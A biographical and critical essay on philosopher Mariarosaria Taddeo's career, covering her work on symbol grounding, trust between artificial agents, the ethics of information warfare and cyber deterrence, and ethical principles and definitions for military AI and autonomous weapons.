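# Mariarosaria Taddeo: a professional biography, from philosophy of information at Padua to defence ethics at Oxford

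## Who is Mariarosaria Taddeo, and what did she study at Bari and Padua?

Mariarosaria Taddeo is an Italian philosopher who works on the ethics of digital technology, especially its use in defence and national security. Since September 2023 she has been Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, where she leads a research group with the same name as her professorship. The institute's staff page, *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*, lists an MA in philosophy from the University of Bari, with a thesis on the symbol grounding problem, and a PhD from the University of Padua on trust in distributed artificial systems. For both degrees she studied artificial agents, which are computational systems that act on their environment, adapt to it and pursue goals without step-by-step human direction. At Bari she asked whether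 the symbols inside such an agent could mean anything to the agent itself, and at Padua she asked what it would mean for one agent to trust another.

### Philosophy of information and Luciano Floridi

Both questions belong to the philosophy of information, which studies what information is and uses the concept to address older questions about knowledge, meaning and ethics. Its founder is Luciano Floridi, Taddeo's most frequent co-author in these years. Floridi (2010) dates the idea to the summer of 1998. Six months later he gave a talk at King's College London titled "Should There Be a Philosophy of Information?", and the essay that set out the programme followed in 2002. Floridi complained that information was one of our most widely used and least understood concepts, and that philosophers had done comparatively little work on it.

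Floridi's moral theory, information ethics, is part of the same project. It extends moral concern to all entities considered as bodies of information, so a person, a river and a database each have some claim to respect simply as organised information, though that claim may be very weak and stronger claims override it. On this view, harm is whatever destroys or corrupts such entities, whether or not they can feel anything. Because the theory covers so much, it is of limited help when claims conflict, but a philosopher who studies machines can use it without first deciding whether they have minds.

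Taddeo and Floridi's careers overlapped at three universities. Floridi was associate professor of logic at Bari from 2002 to 2008 while also working at Oxford, and their first joint article, in 2005, gives a Bari address for both. By 2007 she had moved to Padua, though she also signed as a member of Floridi's research group at Oxford, the Information Ethics Group. In 2008 he took a chair at the University of Hertfordshire, where she later held a fellowship. When the International Association for Computing and Philosophy gave him its Covey Award, it named him as holder of the UNESCO chair in information and computing ethics at Hertfordshire (IACAP, 2012). Both then worked at the OII, which she joined in January 2016. Floridi has since left for Yale, and ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, a 2026 interview, also gives him a chair at Bologna. They still work together, and in 2025 they published *A Companion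 to Digital Ethics* as joint editors.

### Bari: can a machine's symbols mean anything to the machine?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the symbol grounding problem its standard form in 1990. The problem is to explain how the symbols a machine uses could have meaning for the machine itself. A computer handles symbols by their shape, according to rules, but the shape of a symbol gives no clue to what it stands for, because the link between the two is a convention among its users. Similarly, someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find each unknown sign explained only by other unknown signs. When a robot prints the word "horse" in the right places, the meaning is, in Harnad's phrase, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

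In *Solving the symbol grounding problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2005) reviewed fifteen years of attempts. They first set a criterion for success, which they called the "zero semantical commitment condition", or Z condition. A solution may not assume that the agent has built-in semantic resources (innatism) or rely on someone who already understands meanings to supply them from outside (externalism). The agent may use its sensors, memory, computing power and learning procedures, provided that none of these is semantic to begin with.

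Taddeo and Floridi then tested eight proposals against this condition and concluded that none met it. Three, including Harnad's own, treat an agent's internal representations as the meanings of its symbols. Another three try to obtain those representations from the workings of behaviour-based robots. The remaining two use no representations and rely on behaviour and communication.

Their case against Harnad shows how the test works. He had proposed that an agent turns its sensory signals into internal images, sorts these by the features that stay constant across them, and then attaches a name to each class. Taddeo and Floridi imagine an agent called PERC, which sees through a video camera and is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal". A neural network does the sorting. If a trainer supervises the network, the category comes from the trainer, who chose the examples and supplied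 the corrections. If the network organises itself, it still needs built-in biases and feature detectors, and someone outside has to check whether its clusters make sense.

They also consider a reply based on Berkeley's argument against Locke's theory of abstract ideas. Perhaps PERC needs no general idea of a horse and can let one particular horse stand for the rest. But they ask who grouped the horses in the first place, and how PERC would know that the sample horse's four legs are relevant and its white coat is not.

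The point about self-organising networks is open to dispute. We must inspect the clusters to find out what a network has learned, but it does not obviously follow that the network borrowed the meaning from us. The charge of built-in bias is harder to answer, and critics later made it against Taddeo and Floridi themselves. The two were also clear that their verdict was conceptual, so a strategy could fail the Z condition and still work well as engineering.

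Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi (2007) proposed their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*. It rests on what they call action-based semantics, in which the meaning of a symbol is at first the internal state that an agent enters when it performs an action.

Their example is a robot named FOTOC, which moves about a laboratory and has light sensors on its sides. It contains two machines. The first interacts with the room, and each time the robot turns left, for example, this machine enters a particular internal state, S = f(e), where e is the robot's interaction with its environment. The second has no contact with the room and only reads the first machine's states. It pairs each new state with an unused symbol from a stock, stores the pair, and reproduces that symbol whenever the state recurs. The symbol is therefore g(f(e)), a function of the first machine's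 state.

General meanings arise when a machine registers little detail. To explain this, they use Floridi's notion of a level of abstraction, which is the set of features that an observer or device can register, together with the values each feature can take. The machine that deals with the room may not distinguish a left turn of 15 degrees from one of 30. The symbol-making machine registers even less detail and may not distinguish left turns from right ones, in which case its symbol covers turning in general, without anyone having to specify what turns have in common.

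Taddeo and Floridi argue that this satisfies the Z condition because purpose plays no part in the process. The symbol is attached to the turn the robot made, even if accidentally, and not to a goal such as avoiding an obstacle. When agents do pursue goals, their behaviour can have evolved without any semantics, as it did in sunflowers that follow the sun.

Taddeo and Floridi must still explain how an agent comes to reuse its symbols consistently, and they combine two existing tools to do so. Under Hebb's rule, a principle from neuroscience, connections that are active together grow stronger, so a pairing that happens to recur becomes fixed. ELSA, an algorithm for simulating evolution, makes agents compete for energy within their own niche of the environment. If some niches reward stable pairings of states and symbols, agents that form such pairings will spread without a programmer grading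 them. Only then do the agents communicate. One agent sends its symbol for a predator's attack, another either hides or does not, and the survivors learn to link the symbol to their own internal state. This order matters to Taddeo and Floridi because it gives the agents' symbols meaning before the agents communicate, whereas for the later Wittgenstein meaning arises in the shared use of language.

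All of this is a theoretical design. They built no robot and ran no simulation, and they claim only that agents *could* learn in this way.

### The critics

The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka considers it one of the best-developed attempts to solve the problem, but thinks it fails, even by its own standard. She finds the tie between symbols and internal states far too loose, since almost anything can count as the same state at some level of abstraction. She also finds the notion of action seriously defective. Her most damaging objection is that FOTOC's symbols cannot misrepresent, because whatever state occurs, the matching symbol follows. A symbol that can never be wrong gives the robot no usable information, so it is unclear why the robot should have grounded symbols at all.

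Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no system can meet the Z condition. He works from Floridi's 2011 book, which reuses the two articles as chapters. Müller agrees that a rival system breaks the condition whenever something built into it, or a teacher outside it, marks one outcome as better than another. He then poses a dilemma about the two-machine robot. If it is an agent, it has goals, and therefore a standard of success that must have come from somewhere. If it has no goals, it is like the sunflower, which has no semantic resources and means nothing by turning.

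Müller and Bielecka raise the same problem. An agent that uses a symbol with meaning must be able to use it wrongly, and nothing can count as wrong in a process designed to have no purpose. Müller does leave his opponents a possible reply. He thinks plants and protozoa have goals without having semantics, so an agent might also begin with goals but no meanings. However, as Müller reads them, Taddeo and Floridi had criticised rival robots for having just such built-in criteria of success, and they would have to reconsider those criticisms if they gave this reply.

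Their evolutionary story does not remove the difficulty either, because in a simulation, unlike in nature, somebody decides which niches provide energy. Taddeo and Floridi simply suppose that some niches reward the right habit. Müller advises dropping the Z condition and working on what he calls the easy problem, which is to explain and reproduce the behaviour and function of meaning in artificial agents. He ties the hard problem, how physics gives rise to meaning at all, to consciousness and sets it aside.

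Neither Taddeo nor Floridi appears to have answered these critics in print, but Floridi returned to the subject with Jia and Tohmé in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025). They cite both early articles and argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem because the models draw on text written by people who had already grounded the words. Taddeo and Floridi had used the same verb, "circumvent", for the failed strategies of 2005. Floridi and his colleagues now take a strict view of robots. They argue that even an embodied robot merely processes representations of sensor data, and that whether richer contact with the world could ever ground a symbol "remains philosophically contentious". FOTOC, which has only a handful of light sensors, seems unlikely to meet this standard.

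### Padua: trust between artificial agents

For her doctorate Taddeo kept the artificial agents and changed the question. Taddeo (2008), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust in Distributed Systems*, takes up e-trust, the trust that arises in digital settings, including trust between artificial agents. From a review of the literature she drew four problems:

- how to define e-trust;
- whether it can occur in digital environments at all;
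- what part it plays when the agents of a system exchange information and knowledge;
- how it relates to ethics.

She argued that e-trust makes it easier to exchange knowledge. She also argued that e-trust has an ethical nature, and she built the framework for analysing it on Floridi's information ethics. The thesis file in Padua's repository is closed to the public, so the detail that follows comes from the article she published in the journal *Minds and Machines* two years later, the year she won the Simon Award for research in computing and philosophy. The article covers the definition at length but hardly discusses the ethics.

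Taddeo (2010), in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, tries to describe trust without appealing to psychology. This aim was contested. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had argued that trust in the full sense is hard to establish online, where people never meet and feel less moral and social pressure. Taddeo thought such objections could be answered, and focused on artificial agents, which have no mental states or feelings. Their decision criteria come either from a designer or from learning rules that a designer wrote. She also assumes that they are fully rational, have consistent preferences, and always choose the option they prefer most, with "choose", like "trust", used as a technical term.

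An agent that needs something done (the trustor) assesses a candidate (the trustee) by dividing the number of actions in which the candidate succeeded by the number it attempted towards a similar goal. A candidate with 45 successes in 50 attempts has a trustworthiness of 0.9. The trustor trusts only candidates above a threshold, which the designer can fix or the agents can set above their average performance. The threshold must be high enough that delegating offers the trustor a better balance of risk and advantage than acting alone, since otherwise a rational agent would do the job itself.

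An agent is therefore trustworthy only for a particular kind of goal. One that is excellent at collecting data on a user's purchases may be very bad at protecting that user's privacy. It also follows that e-trust can develop only after an agent has a record of results, though agents without a record can still interact, as Crusoe and Friday did. Taddeo answers the objection that many digital interactions happen only once by arguing that the record need not come from dealings with the same partner. Any agent in the system can consult it, much as web users consult a site's pooled ratings.

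Taddeo defines trust as a property of a relation, whereas earlier definitions treat it as a relation between two parties. When a buyer A purchases goods g from a seller B, the purchase is a relation, P(A, B, g), which can take place with or without trust. E-trust is a property T of that purchase, written T(P(A, B, g)), and it consists in the purchase taking the buyer less effort. She argues that if trust were a relation T(A, B) alongside the purchase, A would be trusting B in everything, as though a good seller on eBay must also be a good lawyer or astronaut.

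That argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. It shows that trust concerns some particular matter, but a three-place relation, "A trusts B with g", would capture that equally well. A better reason to favour her version is that it includes how trust changes the purchase: the trustor hands over the task and does not supervise it. In her model, e-trust in practice means delegating without supervision, and the trustee's record justifies doing so.

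Because an artificial agent's time and energy are measurable, Taddeo thinks that the level of trust is measurable too. She proposes the formula

y = (1 − 2x)³

where x is the share of its resources that the trustor uses, from 0 to 1, and y is the level of e-trust. With x = 0 the trustor spends nothing on supervision or on doing the job itself, and y is 1, full trust. With x = 0.25 the bracket is 0.5, and its cube is 0.125. With x = 0.5 the result is 0, which she calls neutral, and with x = 1 it is −1, complete distrust. A trustor that spends a quarter of its resources has thus already lost seven-eighths of its trust.

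The cube is one of the odd powers Taddeo allows, all of which keep distrust negative. She describes the power as an expression of the "friendliness" of the context. The table shows the calculation for three options.

| Resources used (x) | Power 1 | Power 3 | Power 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

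Taddeo reasons that agents have less need to be on guard in a friendly context, so any supervision that does occur should count more heavily against trust. A higher power has that effect only while x is below 0.5. Above 0.5 the effect reverses, and heavy supervision counts as milder distrust in a friendlier setting. Taddeo offers no way to measure friendliness and no reason to start from three, and she doesn't explain why neutrality should fall at exactly half of an agent's resources.

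A larger gap is that the formula omits the success ratio and the threshold, on which the account of trustworthiness rests. An agent that skips supervision because it is overloaded scores the same as one that skips it for good reason. Taddeo comes close to this problem when she discusses human trust. She contrasts a careful customer, who has read reviews of her bank and seen it pay her bills on time, with a gullible one who picked a bank at random to avoid thinking about bills again. Both delegate without supervising. She responds by loosening the definition for human cases, so that the trustor need only *consider* the trustee trustworthy, by criteria that vary from case to case. The looser definition covers the gullible customer but gives up the objective measurement that made the model attractive.

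The paper is about rational software agents, but several of Taddeo's examples are military. Besides refrigerators that order food and a Chicago camera network that looks for signs of crime without a human monitor, she mentions robots that the US army used in "Iran and Afghanistan" (Iran is presumably a slip for Iraq) and machines that people trust to detect possible enemies in an "automatic kill zone" at the borders between Israel and Palestine. She also uses the Predator drone as an example of trust at two levels. Soldiers and commanders trust the system as a whole, while the drone's data-collecting system trusts the broadcast systems to pass on its images without altering them, damaging them or sending them to the wrong users.

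She also expresses the hope that we shall soon trust such robots "to distinguish military enemies from civilians, and not to fire upon the latter". She treats this hope far more warily in her later work on autonomous weapons. She does not apply the model to this case. Under her rule for rational agents, such a robot would earn no trust until it had a record of telling enemies from civilians, and she does not discuss how it would acquire one.

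## How did she come to write about war?

Taddeo took up war as her main subject during a Marie Curie Fellowship at the University of Hertfordshire, which she held from 2010 to 2012 according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. Her topic was information warfare, the use of information and communication technologies by a state or group to attack, disrupt or defend against an opponent. It grew fairly directly out of her earlier work. *Information Warfare*, a 2012 paper that lists her affiliations as Hertfordshire and Oxford, groups such warfare with e-commerce, social networks and e-trust as another result of the spread of computing. It also discusses as weapons the robots on Israel's borders, which she had used as an example of trust in her 2010 article.

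### A broad definition

The 2012 paper groups cyber attacks, robotic weapons and the digital systems through which soldiers communicate. Taddeo argues that at a high level of abstraction they all use computing with an immediate intent to disrupt. Under her definition, a state must endorse the military strategy, which excludes crime, terrorism and activism. The strategy must also aim to immediately disrupt or control the enemy's resources. The agents and targets may be people, machines or software, and the level of violence may range from none to very high.

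She calls this range "transversality" and thinks it is the ultimate difference from classic war. Stuxnet, a computer worm, crossed from the digital world into the physical one when it damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It travelled on USB sticks, searched for a specific configuration of industrial control software and then took over the machinery. Denial-of-service attacks, like those on Estonian institutions in 2007, are much milder. They flood a website with traffic until it stops working. She puts armed robots at the violent end. South Korea's SGR-A1, which patrols the border with the North, can locate a target 500 metres away and, in automatic mode, fire without a soldier's approval.

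The paper soon found readers in the security world. In *How Information Warfare Changes Warfare*, a post on his security blog, Schneier recommended it as "really interesting". Stevens (2012), in *On Information Warfare*, also welcomed it but objected to its vocabulary. Governments and armed forces had largely stopped using the term "information warfare", partly because the technology had become too varied for one label. Drones, for example, depend on computers, yet few specialists would call them agents of information warfare. Stevens also worried that calling cyberspace a "domain" of war, alongside land, sea, air and space, made it sound like something to exert dominion over. He thought a philosopher who hopes to influence governments needs to use terms that they still use.

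In *Information Warfare and Just War Theory*, Taddeo (2014) kept the definition and defended its breadth. She argued that the traditional ethics of war has the same rules for swords, guns and nuclear weapons, so an ethics of information warfare can begin with what its weapons have in common. This is a fair answer about scope, but it does not address Stevens's practical point. In later papers Taddeo mostly wrote of "cyber attacks" and "cyber conflicts", though she continued to call cyberspace a domain.

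### Can an attack that hurts nobody be unjust?

By 2014 Taddeo was Research Fellow in Cyber Security and Ethics in the University of Warwick's Department of Politics and International Studies. She also gave an address at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Her chapter appeared that year in *The Ethics of Information Warfare*, a volume she edited with Floridi, and she made the same argument in a journal article, "Just Information Warfare".

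Both start from just war theory, the tradition of moral rules on when war may be waged and how it may be fought. The theory assumes that war kills people and destroys things, and Taddeo argues that some of its principles give bad answers when war does neither.

One such principle is that war must be a last resort. She imagines a tense dispute between two states that one could end by disabling the other's information systems. Nobody would die, and the attack might prevent a bloody war later. Just war theory still forbids it as a first strike. In the 2012 paper she had conceded that any bloodless first strike would raise the same difficulty, whether or not it involved computers.

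One could avoid this problem by classifying bloodless cyber attacks as espionage, to which the principle does not apply. Taddeo accepts this for some cases. She counts it as pure espionage that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, replaced the bomb-making instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine with cupcake recipes in 2011. But when Israel bombed a site in Syria in 2007, it may have used a computer program to hide its aircraft from Syrian radar. The program would then have been part of the air raid, and a theory that ignored it would cover only part of modern war.

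Another principle requires that a war do more good than harm. If harm means casualties and physical damage, an attack that causes neither automatically meets this requirement, even if it destroys a database of rare historical records. In *What Ethics Has To Do With the Regulation of Cyberwarfare*, Taddeo (2014) criticised the Tallinn Manual, NATO's guide to how international law applies in cyberspace, for similarly overlooking intangible databases and networks.

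The ban on attacking non-combatants also becomes hard to apply, because civilians can fight from home without a uniform. A state may sacrifice privacy and anonymity by putting its whole population under surveillance to find them, or it may give up looking and treat everyone as a target.

Taddeo's remedy is to merge just war theory with information ethics. In Floridi's vocabulary the whole of reality, including digital things and the relations among them, is the infosphere, and harm to anything in it is entropy, a usage unrelated to the one in physics. From this Taddeo derives three principles:

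- A state may wage information warfare only against entities that endanger or disrupt the well-being of the infosphere.
- It ought to do so to preserve that well-being.
- It may not do so to promote that well-being.

She compares information warfare to a police force, which acts when someone has committed a crime or is about to, but isn't responsible for making the city prettier. The means must be proportionate, and the war must not leave more entropy than before.

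Suppose a state erases the only copy of a rival's historical archive and injures nobody. If only physical harm counts, the attack does no harm. Under Taddeo's principles, the archive has a minimal claim to exist, so erasing it is a harm in itself, and because old records pose no threat, they are not a legitimate target. If the files were the code for an imminent attack, the state could erase them, provided that this did less damage than it prevented.

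These are sensible answers, but a theory that starts from people can lead to them too. Historians and citizens lose something when an archive disappears, and a just war theorist could count their loss as harm without granting rights to a database. The theorist could also widen the idea of violence. *Deterrence and Norms to Foster Stability in Cyberspace* (Taddeo, 2018) introduces a journal issue in which Finlay asks whether cyber threats can count as violence.

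The principles are less useful if erasing the archive would avert a war. Taddeo permits an early cyber attack in that case because, she argues, conventional war would cause more entropy. But she offers no way to measure entropy, so nobody can weigh an archive against a number of lives, and the decision depends on the attacker's own forecast that war was coming. She quotes the strategist John Arquilla's warning that information warfare may make preventive war "far more thinkable", and her own solution to the problem of last resort seems to have that effect.

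Her treatment of civilians is also more permissive than it first appears. She replaces the distinction between soldiers and civilians with one between licit and illicit targets, and anyone who adds to the harm becomes a licit target. Because her definition of information warfare includes armed robots, a civilian hacker could in principle be targeted by a drone, and only the requirements on proportionality and overall harm would rule this out.

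### Oxford and the problem of deterrence

It is unclear when Taddeo joined the Oxford Internet Institute. The institute lists her as Researcher from January 2016 and as Research Fellow from October 2017 to January 2020. Yet Scoop's *University of Canterbury Turing expert wins international award*, dated 15 March 2015, already describes her as "of the Oxford Internet Institute". She may have had an affiliation there before her first listed post, but neither page explains the gap. According to the institute's biography, she joined as Senior Research Fellow, but its list of her posts gives her that rank only from January 2020.

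By 2018 she was deputy director of the Digital Ethics Lab at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), which Floridi directed, and a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute in London. Her work had turned from when a state may attack to how it can discourage others from attacking. She led an eight-month pilot study on cyber deterrence, which the OII says was meant to identify the most pressing problems and set an agenda for the theory. The OII also hosted a workshop on the subject. Ryan (2018) recalls that it opened with the question "Does deterrence work in cyberspace?" and that many well-informed analysts had been quick to dismiss deterrence theory as ineffective in practice.

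Strategists developed deterrence theory for conventional and nuclear forces. It explains how a state can prevent an attack by convincing the attacker that the attack would fail or do them more harm than good. In *The limits of deterrence theory in cyberspace*, Taddeo (2018) argued that the theory has only limited use online, because cyber conflict differs fundamentally from the conflicts the theory describes. She outlined the theory's elements in *How to Deter in Cyberspace* (2018), a shorter paper for a European centre on hybrid threats.

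In *The Challenges of Cyber Deterrence*, Taddeo argues that a state can deter by retaliation only if it knows who attacked it, though she accepts that it may not need to know this to deter by defence. Cyber attacks often run in stages through machines in several countries and reuse code from many sources, so even finding the country of origin does not identify the attacker.

The state must also make its threats credible, which depends on its reputation. In cyberspace, reputation is a poor guide to strength because governments hide the attacks they suffer, especially those they fail to stop. Defence does little to deter attackers, since every system has flaws a determined attacker can find, and blocking one attack rarely defeats the attacker. Retaliation might work, but cyber weapons are hard to contain. Stuxnet's designers built it for particular equipment in Iran, but it also infected systems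 in Azerbaijan, Indonesia, India, Pakistan and the United States.

Taddeo concludes that deterrence online needs its own theory and must shift "from threatening to prevailing". She proposes a theory based on target identification, retaliation and demonstration. The defender identifies the system the attack comes from and strikes it, without waiting to learn who is behind the attack. She argues that this shows what the defender can do and so deters the same opponent's next attack, although it will not prevent the current one. Over time the state builds a reputation for retaliating.

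If attackers route their operations through other people's machines, however, the defender may strike a system that belongs to a hospital or a university. Her 2014 principles might permit the strike, since a hijacked computer does endanger the infosphere, but the paper does not discuss the computer's owner. It is also unclear why an attacker who has lost only other people's machines would stop.

She gives no case in which such retaliation worked. Her main evidence that it is feasible is the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which seven AI systems patched their own flaws while attacking those of their rivals. The contest showed that software could do both, but nothing in a competition would lead a program to back down, so whether such retaliation deters attackers remains an open question. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence*, a later article on Dutch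 strategy, calls the deterrent effect of offensive cyber capabilities "ambiguous and challenging to assess", though it also argues that cyber operations can influence adversaries. In *Deterrence in cyberspace*, part of the issue Taddeo edited, Lawson (2018) grants that both denial and punishment are difficult online but considers deterrence essential to strategic stability.

### Rules for states, and the *Nature* comment

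Taddeo never thought that retaliation would be enough, and a year earlier she had been more sceptical of it. In *Deterrence by Norms to Stop Interstate Cyber Attacks*, Taddeo (2017) wrote that offensive strategies had failed to stop escalation and that political ones must succeed. She mainly criticised strategic ambiguity, the policy of not saying which cyber attacks would provoke a response. An American intelligence official had defended the policy by arguing that publishing a red line invites attacks just below it and commits a state to respond to any attack above it. Taddeo replied that the policy sets no limit on most cyber attacks, which destroy nothing and kill nobody.

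In April 2017 the G7 countries agreed on voluntary norms, including one that encourages states to report software flaws. The next month the WannaCry ransomware spread through a flaw that the US National Security Agency had found but had not reported. Taddeo points out that the United States had signed the declaration and faced no sanction. She therefore wanted binding norms and an authority that could investigate attacks, expose the states responsible and punish them. She rejected a body led by private companies as too weak and proposed the UN Security Council instead.

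The choice is awkward because Russia, China and the United States can each veto the Council's decisions, and her own papers link all three to state cyber operations or to breaches of the norms. She expects "problems, mistakes, and even failures" but does not discuss the veto.

In April 2018 she and Floridi took the case for rules to a much wider audience with *Regulate artificial intelligence to avert cyber arms race*, a comment in *Nature*. It opened with the damage done by cyberattacks in 2017. WannaCry had led to the cancellation of more than 19,000 appointments in Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya had cost Merck, Maersk and FedEx about $300 million each. Many states planned to use AI in national cyber defence by the end of the decade. Taddeo and Floridi argued that AI makes deterrence possible because it can find and neutralise the source of an attack without identifying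 the person behind it. They argued that it also makes escalation more likely, because each side responds to more aggressive software with more of its own, which could eventually lead to a physical attack.

Meanwhile talks at the United Nations had stalled. A group of government experts broke up in 2017 without agreeing whether existing law on self-defence, humanitarian conduct and state responsibility applies in cyberspace. The United States wanted to build on that law, while Cuba, Russia and China said that doing so would militarise cyberspace. Taddeo and Floridi asked NATO and the EU to prepare the ground for a new UN effort in three ways:

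- **Legal boundaries.** States should agree which targets are off limits and what counts as a proportionate response. An EU directive already had criteria for identifying critical services such as health, energy and water, and the same criteria could define illegitimate targets.
- **Tests with allies.** Friendly countries should hold "sparring" matches between their AI systems before deploying them, and should have to tell one another about fatal flaws in key systems.
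- **Monitoring and enforcement.** States should agree on how to audit AI-based defence and correct its mistakes. A body such as the Security Council should rule on breaches, with economic or political sanctions to follow.

The proposal on targets is the most practical, because it adapts a list that governments had already accepted for another purpose. Taddeo and Floridi say that the sparring matches would improve an alliance's strategies as well as expose its weaknesses, but a rival outside the alliance might well see the improvement as a reason to speed up its own efforts.

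In their *Nature* comment, Taddeo and Floridi argued that cyberspace needs rules because land, sea, air and space have them. That argument is also in tension with *How to Deter in Cyberspace*, in which Taddeo urged strategists the same year to abandon analogies with existing normative frameworks "altogether". She may have objected only to copying the content of the old rules, but her wording is stronger than that.

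### Advising NATO and the World Economic Forum

Alongside this research, Taddeo was principal investigator of a project to define ethical guidance for regulating cyber conflicts. NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, the kind of institution she was trying to persuade, funded the work. The European Internet Forum gives no dates for the project, but in 2016 she and Ludovica Glorioso published an edited volume on the subject, *Ethics and Policies for Cyber Operations*.

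From 2016 to 2018 she was the Oxford Fellow on the World Economic Forum's Future Council for Cybersecurity, where she helped identify ethical and policy problems that could hold back the development of future societies. From 2018 to 2020 she represented the United Kingdom on a NATO exploratory team on operational ethics and the future security environment. The team was part of NATO's work on human factors and medicine, a wider field than cyber conflict.

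She also began to publish with Tom McCutcheon, a scientist at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research body of the UK Ministry of Defence, which later funded her work on military AI. Their 2019 paper with Floridi, *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, returned to the subject of her doctorate.

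## What did she do as Dstl Ethics Fellow, and what came of it?

In 2020 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, appointed Taddeo its Dstl Ethics Fellow. Dstl and the Turing's Defence and Security Programme funded the work, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Turing appoints Dstl Ethics Fellow Mariarosaria Taddeo* (2020). The announcement, dated 13 May, describes a two-year project, with Taddeo as principal investigator, to develop ethical guidelines for moving AI and data science from research into military use. The project's questions included when armed forces may justifiably use AI, how they can trust it, and who is morally responsible for what autonomous systems do.

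Her Oxford Internet Institute profile instead dates the fellowship from 2021 to 2025. The work probably began earlier, since her first major paper from it includes thanks to people who commented at a Dstl event in 2020. The fellowship also ran well past the planned two years. Oxford Internet Institute's *Leading digital ethics expert awarded Full Professor status* (2023) still lists her as the fellow that September. The institute does not explain how the fellowship was extended or why it ended.

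### Five principles for AI in defence

The first major result was a set of principles. Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, classify military AI by the purpose for which someone uses it, because armed forces can easily turn software designed for one job to another. Two of the four authors, David McNeish and Elizabeth Edgar, worked for Dstl. The fourth, Alexander Blanchard of the Turing, became Taddeo's main co-author on weapons. They distinguish three classes of use:

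- sustainment and support, such as logistics, back-office work and the security of defence networks;
- adversarial and non-kinetic uses, meaning hostile action without physical force, such as cyber operations;
- adversarial and kinetic uses, which range from software that helps soldiers identify targets to lethal autonomous weapons.

Each class on the list adds ethical requirements to those of the class before it. An AI system for cyber attacks has to be as transparent as a logistics program, and it must also avoid escalating a conflict. The five principles cover only the first two classes, and the authors left physical force to a second stage of the project.

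At the time, the US Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, was the only defence body to have published principles of this kind. It had avoided the word "fairness" because, it argued, fights should not be fair. Taddeo and her co-authors thought this misleading, because just war theory lets an army seek an advantage but still distinguishes just from unjust conduct. Sir Chris Deverell, a retired four-star general who advises defence start-ups, defended the board in a 2025 Oxford Internet Institute podcast with Taddeo, *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?* He said that American commanders want an unfair fight because they don't want to risk their soldiers' lives unless they are certain to win. Taddeo accepted that this was the intention but called the wording a missed opportunity.

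One of the paper's examples, an AI system that looks for threats on a defence network, shows what the principles require. The system may scan files, emails and traffic, and verify users' identities by how they move the mouse.

Under the principle of *justified and overridable uses*, the ministry must weigh whether better security justifies monitoring its own staff and possibly losing human expertise. It must also weigh the drawbacks of not using AI, and be able to reverse its decision if the system does harm. The principle of *just and transparent systems and processes* rules out undue discrimination. If the system kept locking out a clerk whose injured hand moved the mouse oddly, auditors should be able to trace the fault through the model, the data and the supplier.

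The principle of *human moral responsibility* offers two ways to decide who answers for such a fault. The first traces responsibility along the chain of command to the person who chose to use the system, if that person had adequate training and information. The second applies when many blameless decisions combine to cause harm. It holds everyone in the network fully responsible, whatever they intended, much as strict liability does in law. It aims to make everyone more careful rather than to punish them.

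*Meaningful human control* requires, at a minimum, someone who understands the system and can unplug it in time. The principle of *reliable AI systems* adds a requirement to monitor the system for as long as it is in use, because small changes to the input can badly degrade an AI model.

If the ministry used the same software to break into an attacker's computer and delete data, that use would fall into the second class and would also have to satisfy the rules of war on necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality. The authors admit that proportionality is hard to judge when the damage is to data or services, a problem Taddeo had already raised in her papers on information warfare.

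The second way of assigning responsibility is the least convincing part. In a large network, one supplier's extra care may barely change the outcome, yet the supplier is fully responsible either way. The authors suggest that the approach works well when people's reputations depend on it, but a ministry would still need to find out who had been careless.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

For the second stage, Taddeo and Blanchard first had to settle what an autonomous weapon system is. They compared 12 official definitions from states, NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022).

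The US definition covers any weapon that, once active, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator supervises and can override it. The ICRC's is similarly broad. Britain's required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no machine could do. France defined such weapons as having no human supervision at all and added that they did not yet exist. China listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills regardless of conditions or targets.

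These differences matter because a government with a very demanding definition can promise never to build autonomous weapons and still build almost anything short of its threshold. In the 2025 podcast, Taddeo dismissed the test of whether a weapon understands its user's intentions as "magic". The test was attributed to China in that conversation, but in her own comparison it is Britain's.

Taddeo and Blanchard propose a definition that is meant to favour neither side of the debate. An autonomous weapon system is an artificial agent that meets three conditions:

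- it can change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention;
- its users deploy it to exert physical force against an object or a person;
- it can "identify, select or attack the target" without another agent's intervention.

It may also be able to change the rules by which it moves between states, which is how they describe learning. A lethal system is one whose goal is to use force against human beings.

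Human control is deliberately absent from the conditions. A weapon can work without human help while a person watches it and can stop it, so autonomy and control can vary separately. Governments can therefore decide how much control they want without waiting to see how autonomous the machines become. Learning is an optional part of the definition, because only the French and Chinese texts mentioned it. Learning matters legally as well as morally, since a weapon that keeps learning after its legal review is no longer quite the weapon the reviewers tested.

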